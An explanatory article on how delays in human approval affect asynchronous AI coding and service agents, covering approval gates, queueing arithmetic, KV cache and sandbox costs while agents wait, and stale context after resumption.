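# Costs of delayed approval when AI agents work asynchronously

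## Why might a delay seem free when nobody is waiting?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by reading files, running commands and using the results to choose the next step. An asynchronous agent does this in the background while the person who gave it the task does other things. Google's *FAQ* for its coding agent, Jules, says that users can submit a task, do something else and come back when it is done. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, single runs of the coding agent Codex regularly last six hours or more, often while the engineers sleep.

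Most asynchronous agents still need a person's approval at some point. An approval gate is a point where an agent's action or finished work cannot proceed until a person approves it. The approval delay is the time from the agent's request to the person's decision, including the hours the request sits unread and the minutes someone spends reading it.

When a person sits watching a slow program, their employer pays for the time they spend watching. In asynchronous work, the program waits for the person, who is busy with something else. If other agents are running in the meantime, work keeps arriving too, so a four-hour delay can easily seem harmless.

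### Where agents stop for a person

Some approval gates apply to a single action in the middle of a task. In Manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that users cannot start a large task and walk away under such settings. Its remedy is auto mode, in which a second model judges each action in the user's place. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. Claude Code still goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in one session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

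A plan gate comes earlier and less often. The agent studies the code, writes down what it intends to change, and edits nothing until the plan is approved. Claude Code offers this as an option, while Jules does it for every task. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, if users navigate away from Jules, a timer will eventually approve the plan. This makes the gate a period for objections, and the timer limits the delay.

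People treat these two gates very differently. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. So an agent that has stopped over one command is nearly always waiting for a yes, whereas the wait for a verdict on a plan quite often changes what the agent goes on to do. (Anthropic published the figures to argue that people click through permission prompts by reflex, which was its case for auto mode.)

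The last gate is review of a finished pull request, a proposed set of code changes that stays on its own branch until someone merges it into the main code. GitHub's Copilot agent works up to this point and then asks for a review. In a repository that requires approvals, the user's own approval of Copilot's pull request does not count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so the change has to wait for somebody else, who may have no particular interest in it. This gate also contains an action gate. By default, the repository's automated workflows, including its tests, do not run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks a button, because those workflows may have access to secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the click slows down the feedback loop and describes a setting that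 lets administrators remove it. Since September 2026, a repository can also count Copilot's own approval towards the required number, though this is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

Approval gates exist outside software too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, distinguishes applications whose user is also the approver from workflows that send the request to a separate reviewer, who answers later. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed teams that run agents in fields from insurance to customer care, and found mandatory human approval at critical steps in public-facing systems.

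### Blocking and handing over

A delay affects an agent differently depending on whether it can work on something else while it waits. A blocked agent does no other work until the decision comes. Claude Code in Manual mode, for example, stops partway through a job with a command ready and can't run it until somebody answers. An agent that hands over has finished its part, so it files the pull request and starts another task, and the change sits in a list with no agent waiting on it.

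Action gates tend to block the agent, while pull-request gates tend to let it hand over its work. Plan gates fall in between, because the plan is complete but none of the work it describes has started.

The match is only rough, though. A reviewer can send a pull request back, which on GitHub only takes a comment that mentions Copilot, and an agent then has to resume the task. An action gate also doesn't have to block. According to Anthropic, when a script runs Claude Code in Manual mode with nobody at the keyboard, a call that needs approval is refused rather than held, unless the user has set up a rule or a program to grant it. This eliminates the delay, but also loses whatever the refused action would have achieved.

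### The claim, and who comes close to making it

The strongest argument that approval delay doesn't matter when many agents run in parallel starts with what a team mostly cares about, which is throughput, the number of tasks it completes per unit of time. A delay lowers throughput only if it leaves something scarce idle. The developer's attention is scarce, but the developer does other work during the delay. Agents are not scarce, because starting another takes only a sentence of typing. So whenever one agent stops to wait, another can start, and the team finishes tasks at the same rate. The developer can also answer requests in batches, at a convenient hour, and read each one properly.

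A standard commercial argument for removing human approval is that people are slow. If a delay does no harm when nobody is waiting, a firm could keep every approval step without losing output.

Some developers have come close to saying that a delay is free when nobody is waiting. *Async Agents Change the Speed vs Quality Calculus* (2025), from the coding-tool company Roo Code, argues that latency differences matter less to someone running a batch of tasks, since no single response holds that person up, and that throughput matters more than response time in many workflows. The post quotes Paige Bailey on starting Jules tasks in ten browser tabs and going for coffee. *Lean Into the Latency* (2026), a podcast episode by the developer coreyja, argues that fighting the latency of agents is a mistake and that developers should design their work around the handoff.

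Roo Code was comparing slow models with fast ones, and coreyja meant the half hour or two hours an agent needs for its work, so neither was talking about approval. That the person may also take hours without doing any harm is an inference from how these developers work, not something either of them says. One reason to hesitate over that inference is that coreyja had about 25 pull requests waiting for review, according to the notes to the same episode.

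Some people do work this way. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that he ran five Claudes in parallel in numbered terminal tabs and relied on system notifications to learn when one needed input (VentureBeat, *The creator of Claude Code just revealed his workflow*). By June 2026 he described using a few hundred agents in a morning and tens of thousands on some days, with Claudes prompting other Claudes (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic’s Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code*). Nobody approves tens of thousands of tasks one at a time, so the claim is most interesting at the smaller scale, where a person could still decide each case.

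The best systematic support comes from the survey by Pan and colleagues, which collected 306 responses from people who build agents and kept the 86 that described systems in production or in a pilot. Of the 53 who answered a question about how slowly their systems could respond, 66% allowed minutes or longer, and 17% said they set no explicit limit. In a separate set of 20 case studies, 15 agents could run asynchronously, and some processed their requests in hourly or overnight batches. Only five needed real-time answers, among them voice agents that had to keep up with human conversation. The interviews suggest that speed mattered little because the agents were doing background chores, such as preparing insurance approvals for clinicians, and even at several minutes per response they were ten times faster than the people who had done the work before. The teams also called the cost of running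 the models negligible beside the cost of expert labour, which supports the idea that extra agents are cheap. These systems spanned 26 fields, with finance and corporate services nearly as common as technology, so the tolerance for delay is not peculiar to programmers.

But the question was about how long the agent may take to respond, not how long the agent, or anyone relying on it, could reasonably wait for a human decision. A hospital that is content to wait ten minutes for a draft might be very unhappy if the draft then sat for a day before someone signed it. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through their own networks, between April and November 2025, and they advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence. The survey does establish that many agents do jobs in which minutes don't matter, which is necessary for the claim but far from sufficient.

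Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely read notes on these tools, runs parallel agents and does not make the claim. Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, begins from his old objection to it: someone has to review AI-generated code, so the natural bottleneck is how fast he can review, and a second agent might only leave him further behind. He changed his habits all the same. He still reviews and lands one significant change at a time, and around that he fits tasks that ask little of him as a reviewer:

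- research and proofs of concept, whose code he does not intend to keep
- explanations of how an existing system works
- small maintenance jobs, such as clearing a warning from the test suite
- work that he has specified in such detail that checking it is quick

He also runs many of his local agents without permission prompts, where he is confident that malicious instructions cannot get in. Willison therefore made parallel work worthwhile by choosing tasks that needed little or no approval, which does not show that slow approval is harmless. His largest case by November 2025 in *16 posts tagged “parallel-agents”* was six agents running the same upgrade prompt on six separate repositories, tasks that barely depend on one another.

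Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, instead cut back on parallel agents. "It's only so much my mind can review," he told the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz in *New trend*.

One very productive team reached the opposite conclusion. Lopopolo describes an OpenAI product for which Codex wrote all the code, in roughly 1,500 pull requests over five months, initially directed by three engineers. Human review is optional and few checks can block a merge because, he writes, with so many agents and so little human attention, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." He adds that the policy would be irresponsible at low throughput. This is one team's judgement about an internal beta, and the post does not measure the losses from waiting. Still, the team chose to remove the wait even though it had all the parallel agents it could use.

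### Five agents and a four-hour wait

Suppose an agent works on a task for 1 hour, then blocks for 4 hours until a person decides. One agent then completes a task every 5 hours.

Now take five agents and start them an hour apart.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 | Hour 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | works | waits | waits | waits | waits | works | waits |
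| Agent B | – | works | waits | waits | waits | waits | works |
| Agent C | – | – | works | waits | waits | waits | waits |
| Agent D | – | – | – | works | waits | waits | waits |
| Agent E | – | – | – | – | works | waits | waits |

Agent A gets its decision at the end of hour 5 and starts a new task. Agent B gets its decision at the end of hour 6, and so on round the ring. From hour 5 onwards, exactly one agent is working at any moment, and together the agents produce one approved task every hour. A single agent that never had to wait would produce the same, so the four-hour delay does not show up in throughput.

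In general, if the work takes $w$ hours and the delay is $d$ hours, then $N$ blocked agents complete $N/(w+d)$ tasks an hour. Matching one agent that never waits takes $N = (w+d)/w$ agents, which is 5 here. If the average delay grows to 16 hours, about the length of a night away from the desk, it takes 17 agents.

That formula assumes one gate per task. An agent that stops four times during a one-hour task, waiting four hours for permission each time, needs 17 hours to finish, and keeping up the pace again takes 17 agents. Agents often stop mid-task. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of the deployed agents in their survey run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, although intervention includes more than approval.

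Each task still takes 5 hours from start to approval. For a run of $n$ tasks, the last approval comes at hour $n+4$, compared with hour $n$ for a single agent that never waits. A hundred tasks take 104 hours instead of 100, a difference hardly anyone would notice. But one urgent repair takes 5 hours instead of 1, and the other four agents can't speed it up. The claim that the delay is free therefore works best for long streams of routine work and is of little use to someone who needs one particular answer.

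The comparison also slightly favors the claim, because it shows only that five agents that wait complete as much as one that doesn't. With instant approval, the five would complete five tasks an hour, so the delay removes four fifths of their potential output. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that agents are cheap and that anyone who wants five tasks an hour can run 25 of them, but then the delay is free only if the extra agents cost nothing.

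Little's law shows where the delay went. The law carries the name of John Little, an operations researcher who proved it in 1961, and it says that the average number of items waiting equals the average rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one waits:

$$L = \lambda W$$

In the example, one finished task arrives at the gate each hour and waits 4 hours, so on average $1 \times 4 = 4$ tasks are awaiting a decision. The table shows these four waiting tasks in every column from hour 5 on. Including the task an agent is working on, five tasks are always in progress, meaning started but not yet approved and delivered. If 25 agents finished five tasks an hour between them, 20 tasks would be awaiting a decision.

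The law is useful because it assumes so little. Arrivals can be regular or come in bursts, and the reviewer can take requests in any order. The only requirement is that the averages settle down over the long run, which they don't if requests keep arriving faster than anyone decides them. The law also holds whether or not the agents block. Suppose the five blocked agents are replaced with a single agent that hands over each pull request and immediately starts the next task. That agent completes a task an hour by itself, and four pull requests are still waiting.

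The same calculation can also estimate the wait from the size of the backlog. For example, coreyja mentions a backlog of about 25 pull requests but gives no arrival rate. If five new ones arrived each day and the backlog held steady, each would wait five days on average. Lopopolo reports that his team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, so three engineers would produce about ten a day. If each pull request had to wait a day for a human decision, about ten would have been in the queue at all times.

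### What has to be true for the wait to be free

A constant backlog of four tasks awaiting a decision is harmless only under certain conditions. The example assumed all of these conditions, and the following sections test them.

1. Paused work costs nothing to hold. At every moment four of the five agents are doing nothing, and the arithmetic charged nothing for the machines and memory that keep them ready to resume.

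2. Proposals do not go out of date. The person decides at hour 5 on work that the agent did in hour 1. If all five agents change the same code, then in steady running four other changes have gained approval since the agent began, and the proposal has to be as good after them as it was before.

3. Tasks are independent. Agent B could start in hour 2 only because it needed nothing from agent A. The programmer Phoenix (2026), in *Dependency Chains Gate Your Throughput*, observes that most advice on working with agents assumes tasks of this sort, and that it falls apart when one feature builds on another.

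4. Adding agents does not lengthen the delay. The example kept the wait at 4 hours while the number of decisions rose from one every five hours to one every hour, all of them presumably made by the same person. Starting an agent takes a keystroke, as Osmani, in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, points out, but somebody then has to check what came back and reconcile it with whatever the other agents touched.

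## What does a paused agent keep using?

What each of the four waiting agents in the example occupies depends on what it had already started. Suppose a coding agent has read part of a codebase, edited six files and set up a test database, and now wants permission to run a command that restructures the database. While it waits, it can hold:

- memory on a GPU, the kind of processor that runs the language model. Whoever operates the model pays for this, and may pass some of the cost on in the price of resuming.
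- a sandbox, which is an isolated machine or container in which the agent runs code, along with its disk and any services the agent has started. The customer usually rents this by the second or the hour.
- a place under the provider's limit on how many sandboxes one account can run at once. The customer loses the use of another agent that could have run there.
- a lock on a file or database table, or sole use of a shared test database. The cost falls on colleagues who need the same thing, and no invoice shows it.

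An agent that hands over a pull request can give up all four, because the finished change is in the repository. It needs its conversation back only if the reviewer asks for something else.

### Why a paused conversation takes up so much memory

A language model reads text in tokens, which are pieces of roughly four characters. For each token it computes numbers, called keys and values, that it uses when processing later tokens. The server stores these numbers, rather than the text, in a KV cache so that the model can continue a long conversation without processing all of it again, as OpenAI explains in its guide to prompt caching.

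The cache is far bigger than the text. For Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, Choi and Joshi (2026), in *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales*, give its size as

$$80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes per token}$$

The model has 80 layers, and each layer has 8 heads that store a key and a value for every token. Each key or value consists of 128 two-byte numbers.

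Agents accumulate a lot of tokens. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analyzed two weeks of traffic, 11.7 million requests, on a commercial platform whose agents do coding, data analysis and office work. The median request contained about 70,000 tokens. That is some 280 kilobytes as plain text, but the KV cache would take up 23 gigabytes at Llama's rate. Each of the GPUs that Choi and Joshi used has 94 gigabytes, which must also hold the model. The cache size per token varies by model. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) puts the reusable cache for two coding agents in production at a large cloud provider at 3 to 134 gigabytes on GLM-4.7.

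A server can always rebuild the cache from the text, so discarding the cache loses no information. The operator only has to work out which option uses the fewest resources: keeping the cache on the GPU, moving it to the server's ordinary memory, or discarding it and recomputing it later.

Existing systems handle an agent's cache differently while the agent runs a tool, such as a search or a test suite. According to *TripleKV* (2026), Continuum leaves the cache on the GPU. TokenCake moves it to ordinary memory and brings it back shortly before the agent's predicted return. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, moves it off the GPU and reloads it only when the next request arrives. *SAGA* (2026) sets a timer for keeping the cache, by default long enough to cover 95% of past calls to the same tool, and shortens it as GPU memory fills from 70% to 90%.

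These designs suit pauses of a few seconds. In the traces behind MORI, another such system, the median tool call took 1.1 seconds. An approval may take hours, and Choi and Joshi asked what the right choice would be for a wait that long.

### The break-even time

They measure costs in GPU-seconds, meaning seconds of one GPU's capacity that no other request can use. A pause of $t$ seconds costs

$$C(t) = \alpha t + \beta$$

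where $\alpha$ is the holding cost, the cost per second of keeping the task ready, and $\beta$ is a one-time cost to resume. Keeping the cache on the GPU has a holding cost but costs nothing to resume. Discarding it has no holding cost, but the server has to redo the computation. Ordinary memory is nearly free on both counts, as long as there is room in it.

The numbers come from a server with four Nvidia H100 GPUs, which together could hold the KV cache of 680,768 tokens. A typical paused conversation took up 3,000 tokens of its own, so holding it used $4 \times 3{,}000 / 680{,}768 = 0.0176$ GPU-seconds for each second of the pause. Recomputing those tokens occupied all four GPUs for 0.479 seconds, or 1.91 GPU-seconds. Choi and Joshi allow 0.02 GPU-seconds for copying the cache back from ordinary memory, since the GPUs can do other work during most of the transfer.

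Keeping the cache on the GPU stops being cheaper than discarding it when the holding cost reaches the cost of recomputing:

$$t^* = \frac{1.91}{0.0176} \approx 109 \text{ seconds}$$

Against ordinary memory the break-even time is only about one second. At longer waits the difference becomes very large:

| Cost in GPU-seconds | 1-minute wait | 30-minute wait | 4-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep on the GPU | 1.06 | 31.7 | 253 |
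| Move to ordinary memory, if there is room | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Discard and recompute | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

For the four-hour wait in the example, keeping the cache on the GPU costs more than 130 times as much as discarding it.

A longer conversation doesn't change the break-even time much, because it takes more GPU time both to hold and to recompute. Choi and Joshi also measured a complete conversation of about 8,400 tokens, none of which the server had already stored. By their figures, holding it takes 0.0494 GPU-seconds per second and recomputing it takes about 5.5 GPU-seconds, so the break-even time is 111 seconds. The type of GPU matters more. Across three types, the break-even time ranged from 43.5 to 112 seconds.

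### What happened with 72 paused conversations

Choi and Joshi used recordings from τ²-bench to see what an agent has in memory at an approval gate. In this benchmark, an AI agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, and both businesses require the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes an order or a booking. From 2,624 published runs, the researchers kept the 2,161 in which the agent made such a change, and cut each one off just before the first change. The median length of these shortened conversations was 8,400 tokens. About 5,400 of those tokens were instructions shared by many conversations, so the server can store them once. The calculation above uses the other 3,000.

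Next they paused up to 72 of these conversations on the four-GPU server while 48 other clients kept it fully busy. They altered vLLM so that it could not remove the paused conversations from GPU memory. With 72 paused, the conversations filled 89% of the space for KV caches, and goodput, the number of active requests the server completes per second, fell by 41%. About 81 paused conversations would have filled the space completely.

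The 41% loss occurs when every paused agent has to stay on the GPU, which an ordinary server doesn't require. Unmodified vLLM evicted most of the paused conversations when active requests needed the space, and its goodput stayed nearly flat. In a separate test with three new requests a second, it kept all the paused conversations on the GPU when there were 25, but only 10–14% when there were 50 or more. At half that request rate, it kept at least 97% of even the largest set because nothing else needed the memory.

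Eviction makes resuming slower. The first token of the agent's reply arrived after 66–75 milliseconds when the cache was still on the GPU, compared with 687–705 milliseconds after an eviction. Somebody who took 30 minutes to approve a refund won't notice the extra 0.6 seconds.

Recomputing takes few resources for one agent, but an operator with thousands of paused agents would rather avoid it, and ordinary memory eventually fills up. Suppose memory has room for 425 conversations, the figure Choi and Joshi use in their simulations, and the average wait is half an hour. By Little's law, 850 approval requests an hour would fill it. A single team is unlikely to send that many, but a company serving many customers from the same machines could.

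Choi and Joshi built a controller for this situation. It moves each paused conversation to ordinary memory immediately and then follows one of two policies, which it has selected beforehand by replaying a sample of waits:

- keep the cache until the person answers
- discard it after a time limit, which gets shorter as requests arrive faster

The time limit works well when many people answer quickly, because a conversation still waiting after several minutes will then probably wait much longer. In their setup, the limit helped when at least 39% of waits were shorter than the 109-second break-even time. Below that share, it mostly discarded caches that the agents would soon need.

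At twice the request rate that fills ordinary memory, the controller achieved 23–51% higher goodput than vLLM, with or without ordinary memory to fall back on, 22–29% higher than MORI and 41–52% higher than Continuum. Keeping more caches didn't always mean completing more requests. When half the waits were short and half were long, the controller kept fewer of the paused caches until their agents resumed than MORI did (17.6% against 21.9%), but it completed more active requests a second (1.07 against 0.83).

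The comparison with rival systems is rough. MORI has no public code, so Choi and Joshi reimplemented its policy, and the public version of Continuum lacks the part that predicts how long a pause will last. All the measurements use one family of models.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment involved no people. Choi and Joshi drew the waits from probability distributions with an average of 30 minutes. A language model played the customer and approved between 93% and 96% of the requests, close to the 97% that Anthropic reports for permission prompts in Claude Code. The researchers also had no production data on how often a real operator runs out of ordinary memory. Their study shows how much harm a bad policy could do, but not how much operators now lose to approval delays.

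### How long real users took to answer

Zheng and colleagues do have production data, although it covers all questions to users, not only approvals. When an agent on their platform called a tool to ask the user something, the median gap before its next request was 47 seconds. About 7% of gaps were longer than five minutes, and 1% were longer than 25 minutes. The 30-minute average in Choi and Joshi's experiment is thus longer than 99% of these gaps.

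For a 47-second wait, keeping the cache on the GPU would use about 0.8 GPU-seconds by Choi and Joshi's figures, less than half of what recomputing it would take. So the usual tool-call systems would handle most of these questions reasonably well. But people who answer in 47 seconds are probably sitting at the keyboard, which makes them a poor guide to asynchronous work. Questions that nobody answered also have no response time to measure.

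A timer based on typical durations handles the few long waits badly. Because 7% of answers took more than five minutes, *SAGA*'s 95% rule would keep every cache for more than five minutes, well past the break-even time, unless memory was running short. Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a model of their own traffic, in which a longer tail of waits did not necessarily justify keeping caches longer.

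The same study also found that much of the cache was often unusable after an agent asked the user a question. The typical request after a user's answer took about 99% of its input from the cache, but 22.8% of such requests took less than half. After a call to a sub-agent, a helper agent that handles part of a task, only 10.7% of requests took less than half, even though those pauses were about as likely to exceed five minutes. So the length of the wait can't be the whole explanation. A server also has to recompute input when something earlier in the conversation has changed, or when the request reaches a machine that doesn't hold the cache.

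### What the customer pays to resume

A customer who uses a model over the internet pays for tokens, not GPU-seconds. Prompt caching makes those tokens much cheaper, but the discount expires once the provider no longer has the conversation in its cache.

By default, a cached conversation expires five minutes after its last use, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 input at \$4 per million tokens without caching, \$5 to write to the cache for five minutes, \$8 to write for an hour, and \$0.20 to read from the cache.

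OpenAI guarantees the lower price for at least 30 minutes on its recent models, or for 12 hours if the customer pays twice as much for the write. On the price list that OpenAI published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra cost \$12.50 per million tokens for an ordinary cache write and \$1 for a read. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, higher rates apply to requests above 272,000 tokens, so they don't affect a session of 150,000. The input cost of resuming such a session is:

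| Model and cache lifetime | Before expiry | After expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 minutes | \$0.03 | \$0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 1 hour | \$0.03 | \$1.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 30 minutes | \$0.15 | \$1.88 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 12 hours | \$0.15 | \$3.75 |

The right-hand column assumes that the customer writes the session to the cache again with the same lifetime.

With the default settings on Opus 5.5, an approval that comes after more than five minutes costs an extra 72 cents. With one such delay per task, a hundred tasks cost an extra \$72. An agent that stops four times during a task can incur the extra cost each time, though the earlier stops cost less because the conversation is still shorter.

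If a developer's time costs \$60 an hour, the 72-cent penalty equals 43 seconds of work. A developer who interrupts other work to answer within five minutes, just to keep the cache from expiring, probably loses more time than that.

Paying for a longer lifetime sometimes saves money. On Opus 5.5, the one-hour write costs 45 cents more than the five-minute write and saves 72 cents if the answer comes between five minutes and an hour later, so one such wait is enough to justify it. On GPT-6 Astra, the 12-hour write costs \$1.88 more than the default and saves only \$1.73 over one long wait, so the same text would have to be kept through at least two long waits to justify it.

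A customer could instead keep the five-minute cache alive by sending a tiny request just before it expires. Each request costs 3 cents on Opus 5.5, plus a few tokens of output. After about two hours, the requests have cost as much as the 75 cents needed to write the session to the cache again. Over a four-hour wait, they would cost about \$1.44, nearly twice as much as rewriting it.

Providers have been cutting the price of reading from a cache, which makes expiry more expensive by comparison. A cache read costs a tenth of the ordinary input price on most Claude models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. On Fable 5.2, resuming an agent with 150,000 tokens of context costs 3 cents before the cache expires and \$1.50 afterwards, or 50 times as much.

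Customers can't tell from these prices where the provider keeps the cache. OpenAI says the minimum lifetime determines whether a customer gets the lower price, but doesn't guarantee reuse of the stored numbers or a faster response. Microsoft keeps caches for several older OpenAI models on its cloud for up to 24 hours by moving them from memory to storage attached to the GPU machine. The provider therefore faces the same choice as Choi and Joshi's controller, and a fixed price protects the customer from the consequences of that choice.

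### Four sandboxes for four hours

E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, charges for the processors and memory that the customer has reserved, whether or not the agent uses them. Its default sandbox has two virtual processors and half a gibibyte (GiB) of memory. At the rates in E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?*, an hour costs

$$2 \times \$0.0504 + 0.5 \times \$0.0162 = \$0.109$$

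E2B charges \$1.74 to keep the example's four waiting sandboxes running for four hours, and nothing if the customer suspends them. Leaving them running for the same time would cost \$8.52 if each had eight virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory.

OpenAI rents containers in 20-minute sessions, at prices from 3 cents for 1 GB of memory to \$1.92 for 64 GB. Keeping four containers up for four hours would take 48 sessions, which cost \$1.44 at the smallest size and \$92.16 at the largest. Vercel, a hosting company, bills for processor time only while the processor is active but bills for memory as long as the customer has it reserved, so an agent waiting in a running sandbox still costs money. In Claude Managed Agents, a service where Anthropic runs the agent for the customer, a session costs 8 cents an hour, excluding time spent waiting for the user to confirm a tool call.

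Limits on the number and length of sessions can matter more than the bill. Vercel's Hobby plan allows 10 sandboxes at once, each for up to 45 minutes, and its Pro plan allows 10,000, each for up to 24 hours. E2B's Hobby plan lets a sandbox run continuously for up to one hour. On either Hobby plan, a sandbox can't keep running through a four-hour wait.

The limit on running sandboxes can also stop a team from making up for delays by starting more agents. With an average delay of 16 hours, the example needed 17 agents to match one that never waits. An account limited to 10 running sandboxes can't reach that rate if every waiting agent keeps its sandbox running. According to E2B, suspended sandboxes don't count towards its limit, so suspending them avoids this problem as well as the charge for running them.

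### Saving the state and switching the machine off

The usual remedy is a snapshot, a copy of the sandbox that the provider can reload later. E2B's *Sandbox persistence* describes a snapshot of both disk and memory, so running programs and their variables are still there when the agent returns. Suspending takes about four seconds per GiB of memory, and resuming takes about one second. For the default sandbox, the total is roughly three seconds, which is negligible compared with the time almost any human decision takes.

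E2B suspends a sandbox at its time limit only if the customer has chosen that setting. By default, it kills the sandbox, which then can't be resumed. A developer who left the default in place and came back from lunch could find that the agent's files were gone, along with the command it was waiting to run. E2B says it keeps a suspended sandbox until someone deletes it, or for a period the customer chooses.

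A customer can also save only the disk. The files survive, but the sandbox restarts when the agent resumes, so any server or test the agent had left running is lost. E2B occasionally saves only the disk automatically, if the host machine repeatedly rejects a full snapshot for about two minutes.

Many agents don't need a snapshot of a whole machine, because the program that runs the agent can save a record of its workflow state: the conversation, the steps it has completed and the action that needs approval. The program then shuts down. When the decision arrives, any machine can load the record and carry on. Choi and Joshi mention that agent frameworks already provide an interrupt for human approval. For a customer-service agent waiting to issue a refund, the record might be a few hundred kilobytes. But it contains only what the programmer thought to save. If the program restarts an interrupted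 step from the beginning, it may also repeat something the agent had already done, such as sending an email.

Neither method preserves connections to other computers. E2B warns that suspending a sandbox disconnects everyone using a service inside it, and that they must reconnect afterwards. The agent's own connections to outside services are lost too. If the agent was partway through changing a database elsewhere, that database will usually drop the idle connection eventually and undo the unfinished change.

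Suspending an agent's sandbox may help other people if it closes the agent's database connection. While the sandbox runs, an unfinished change can lock part of the database for the whole four-hour wait, but the lock normally disappears when the connection closes. Suspension doesn't release a reservation, however. If a shared list assigns the team's only test database to agent A, the database stays assigned to A while its sandbox is suspended, and A can't give it up until somebody resumes the sandbox.

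Such a reservation can eliminate the benefit of running agents in parallel. Suppose all five agents in the example need that one test database, and each keeps it from the start of its task until the decision. Each task then occupies the database for five hours, so the five agents together complete one task every five hours, the same rate as a single agent. The team needs five databases, or a rule that an agent releases the database before it asks for approval.

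Access tokens can also expire while an agent is paused. Many systems issue tokens that work for an hour or less, and saving one in a snapshot doesn't extend that time. If an agent resumes after four hours, the command a person has just approved may fail because the login is no longer valid. The program that resumes the agent can fetch a new token first, which is safer than leaving a long-lived password in a snapshot that the provider keeps indefinitely. However, a new token doesn't update the agent's conversation, which is restored unchanged, including anything that stopped being true during the wait.

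## What goes out of date before the approval arrives?

An agent that resumes after four hours works from the text of its conversation, including the files it read, its test results, the ticket describing the task, and the price a supplier quoted. Some of this may be stale context, which is information that was true when the agent read it but no longer is. Even a perfect snapshot doesn't fix this, because it restores exactly what the agent read.

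The approver also forgets what the task was about, and the proposed action may stop being a good idea. These problems can occur separately. For example, an agent can reread every file while the approver has no memory of asking for the change, and an approver who remembers everything can still approve an order whose price rose a minute ago.

### Old facts in a restored session

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give an exact definition. Let $o_i$ be what the agent saw when it read a source $R$ at step $i$, and let $C_j$ be the text in front of the model at a later step $j$. Then

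$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C_j \ \text{ and } \ o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R)$$

In one example, an agent reads that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Somebody lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent then answers that an order of 60 doesn't qualify.

Information goes stale when the thing it describes changes, so a stock price can be stale after a second, while a file that nobody has touched for six months is still current. A longer approval delay leaves more time for something to change. If changes to the things an agent relies on arrive at random, at an average rate of $r$ per hour, the chance that nothing has changed after $t$ hours is $e^{-rt}$. At an average of one change a day, that chance is 85% after a 4-hour wait and 51% after a 16-hour wait.

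To see what agents do with stale context, Liu and colleagues took 40 questions whose answers depend on facts in several documents. They altered one or more of those facts before the agent started, and changed the file back as soon as the agent had read the altered version. An agent that relied on its memory of the file would therefore tend to answer wrongly. The number of correct answers out of 40 was:

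| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| File never changed | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| File changed, no notice | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| One-line notice that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Agent had to view the exact change before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Program corrected or removed the old text | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The one-line notice helped mainly when it led the agent to reread the file. After a notice, GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file and in 6 of the 22 where it did not.

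The last row is the researchers' own system, Concord, which records the source of each passage in the conversation. When a source changes slightly, Concord corrects the passage in place. After a bigger change, it removes the passage and makes the agent reread the source. The perfect score comes from favorable conditions, since all the sources were local files and all the edits went through a tool that Concord monitors. A customer's agent gets no such notice when a supplier changes a price on its website. Correcting an early passage can also mean paying to reprocess the text after it.

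Concord doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions that the agent based on the old text, and a request for approval depends on such a decision. If an agent read a price of \$45 and concluded that an order fits the budget, correcting the price in its notes doesn't change that conclusion.

### Does the agent notice that time has passed?

A program can give an agent the current time when the agent resumes work, but whether that is enough depends on how the agent uses it.

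In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models look information up again when a person would. They wrote conversations in which an agent had already looked something up, then varied the time before the user's next question. Human annotators judged whether the agent should look it up again or answer from what it had. On a scale where guessing earns 50%, the best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps and no more than 65% with them. With timestamps, most models looked things up more often, including when people thought it unnecessary. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, and extra training helped the smaller open models a lot. However, most of the models tested are now old.

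A more recent experiment more closely resembles a paused session. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, gave agents a saved conversation about an appointment on a set date, such as a medical check-up, and notes on how to prepare for it. The user returned 30 or 120 days after the appointment, with no record of whether it had taken place, and asked how to plan the evening. A sensible agent would drop the preparation advice and perhaps ask what happened.

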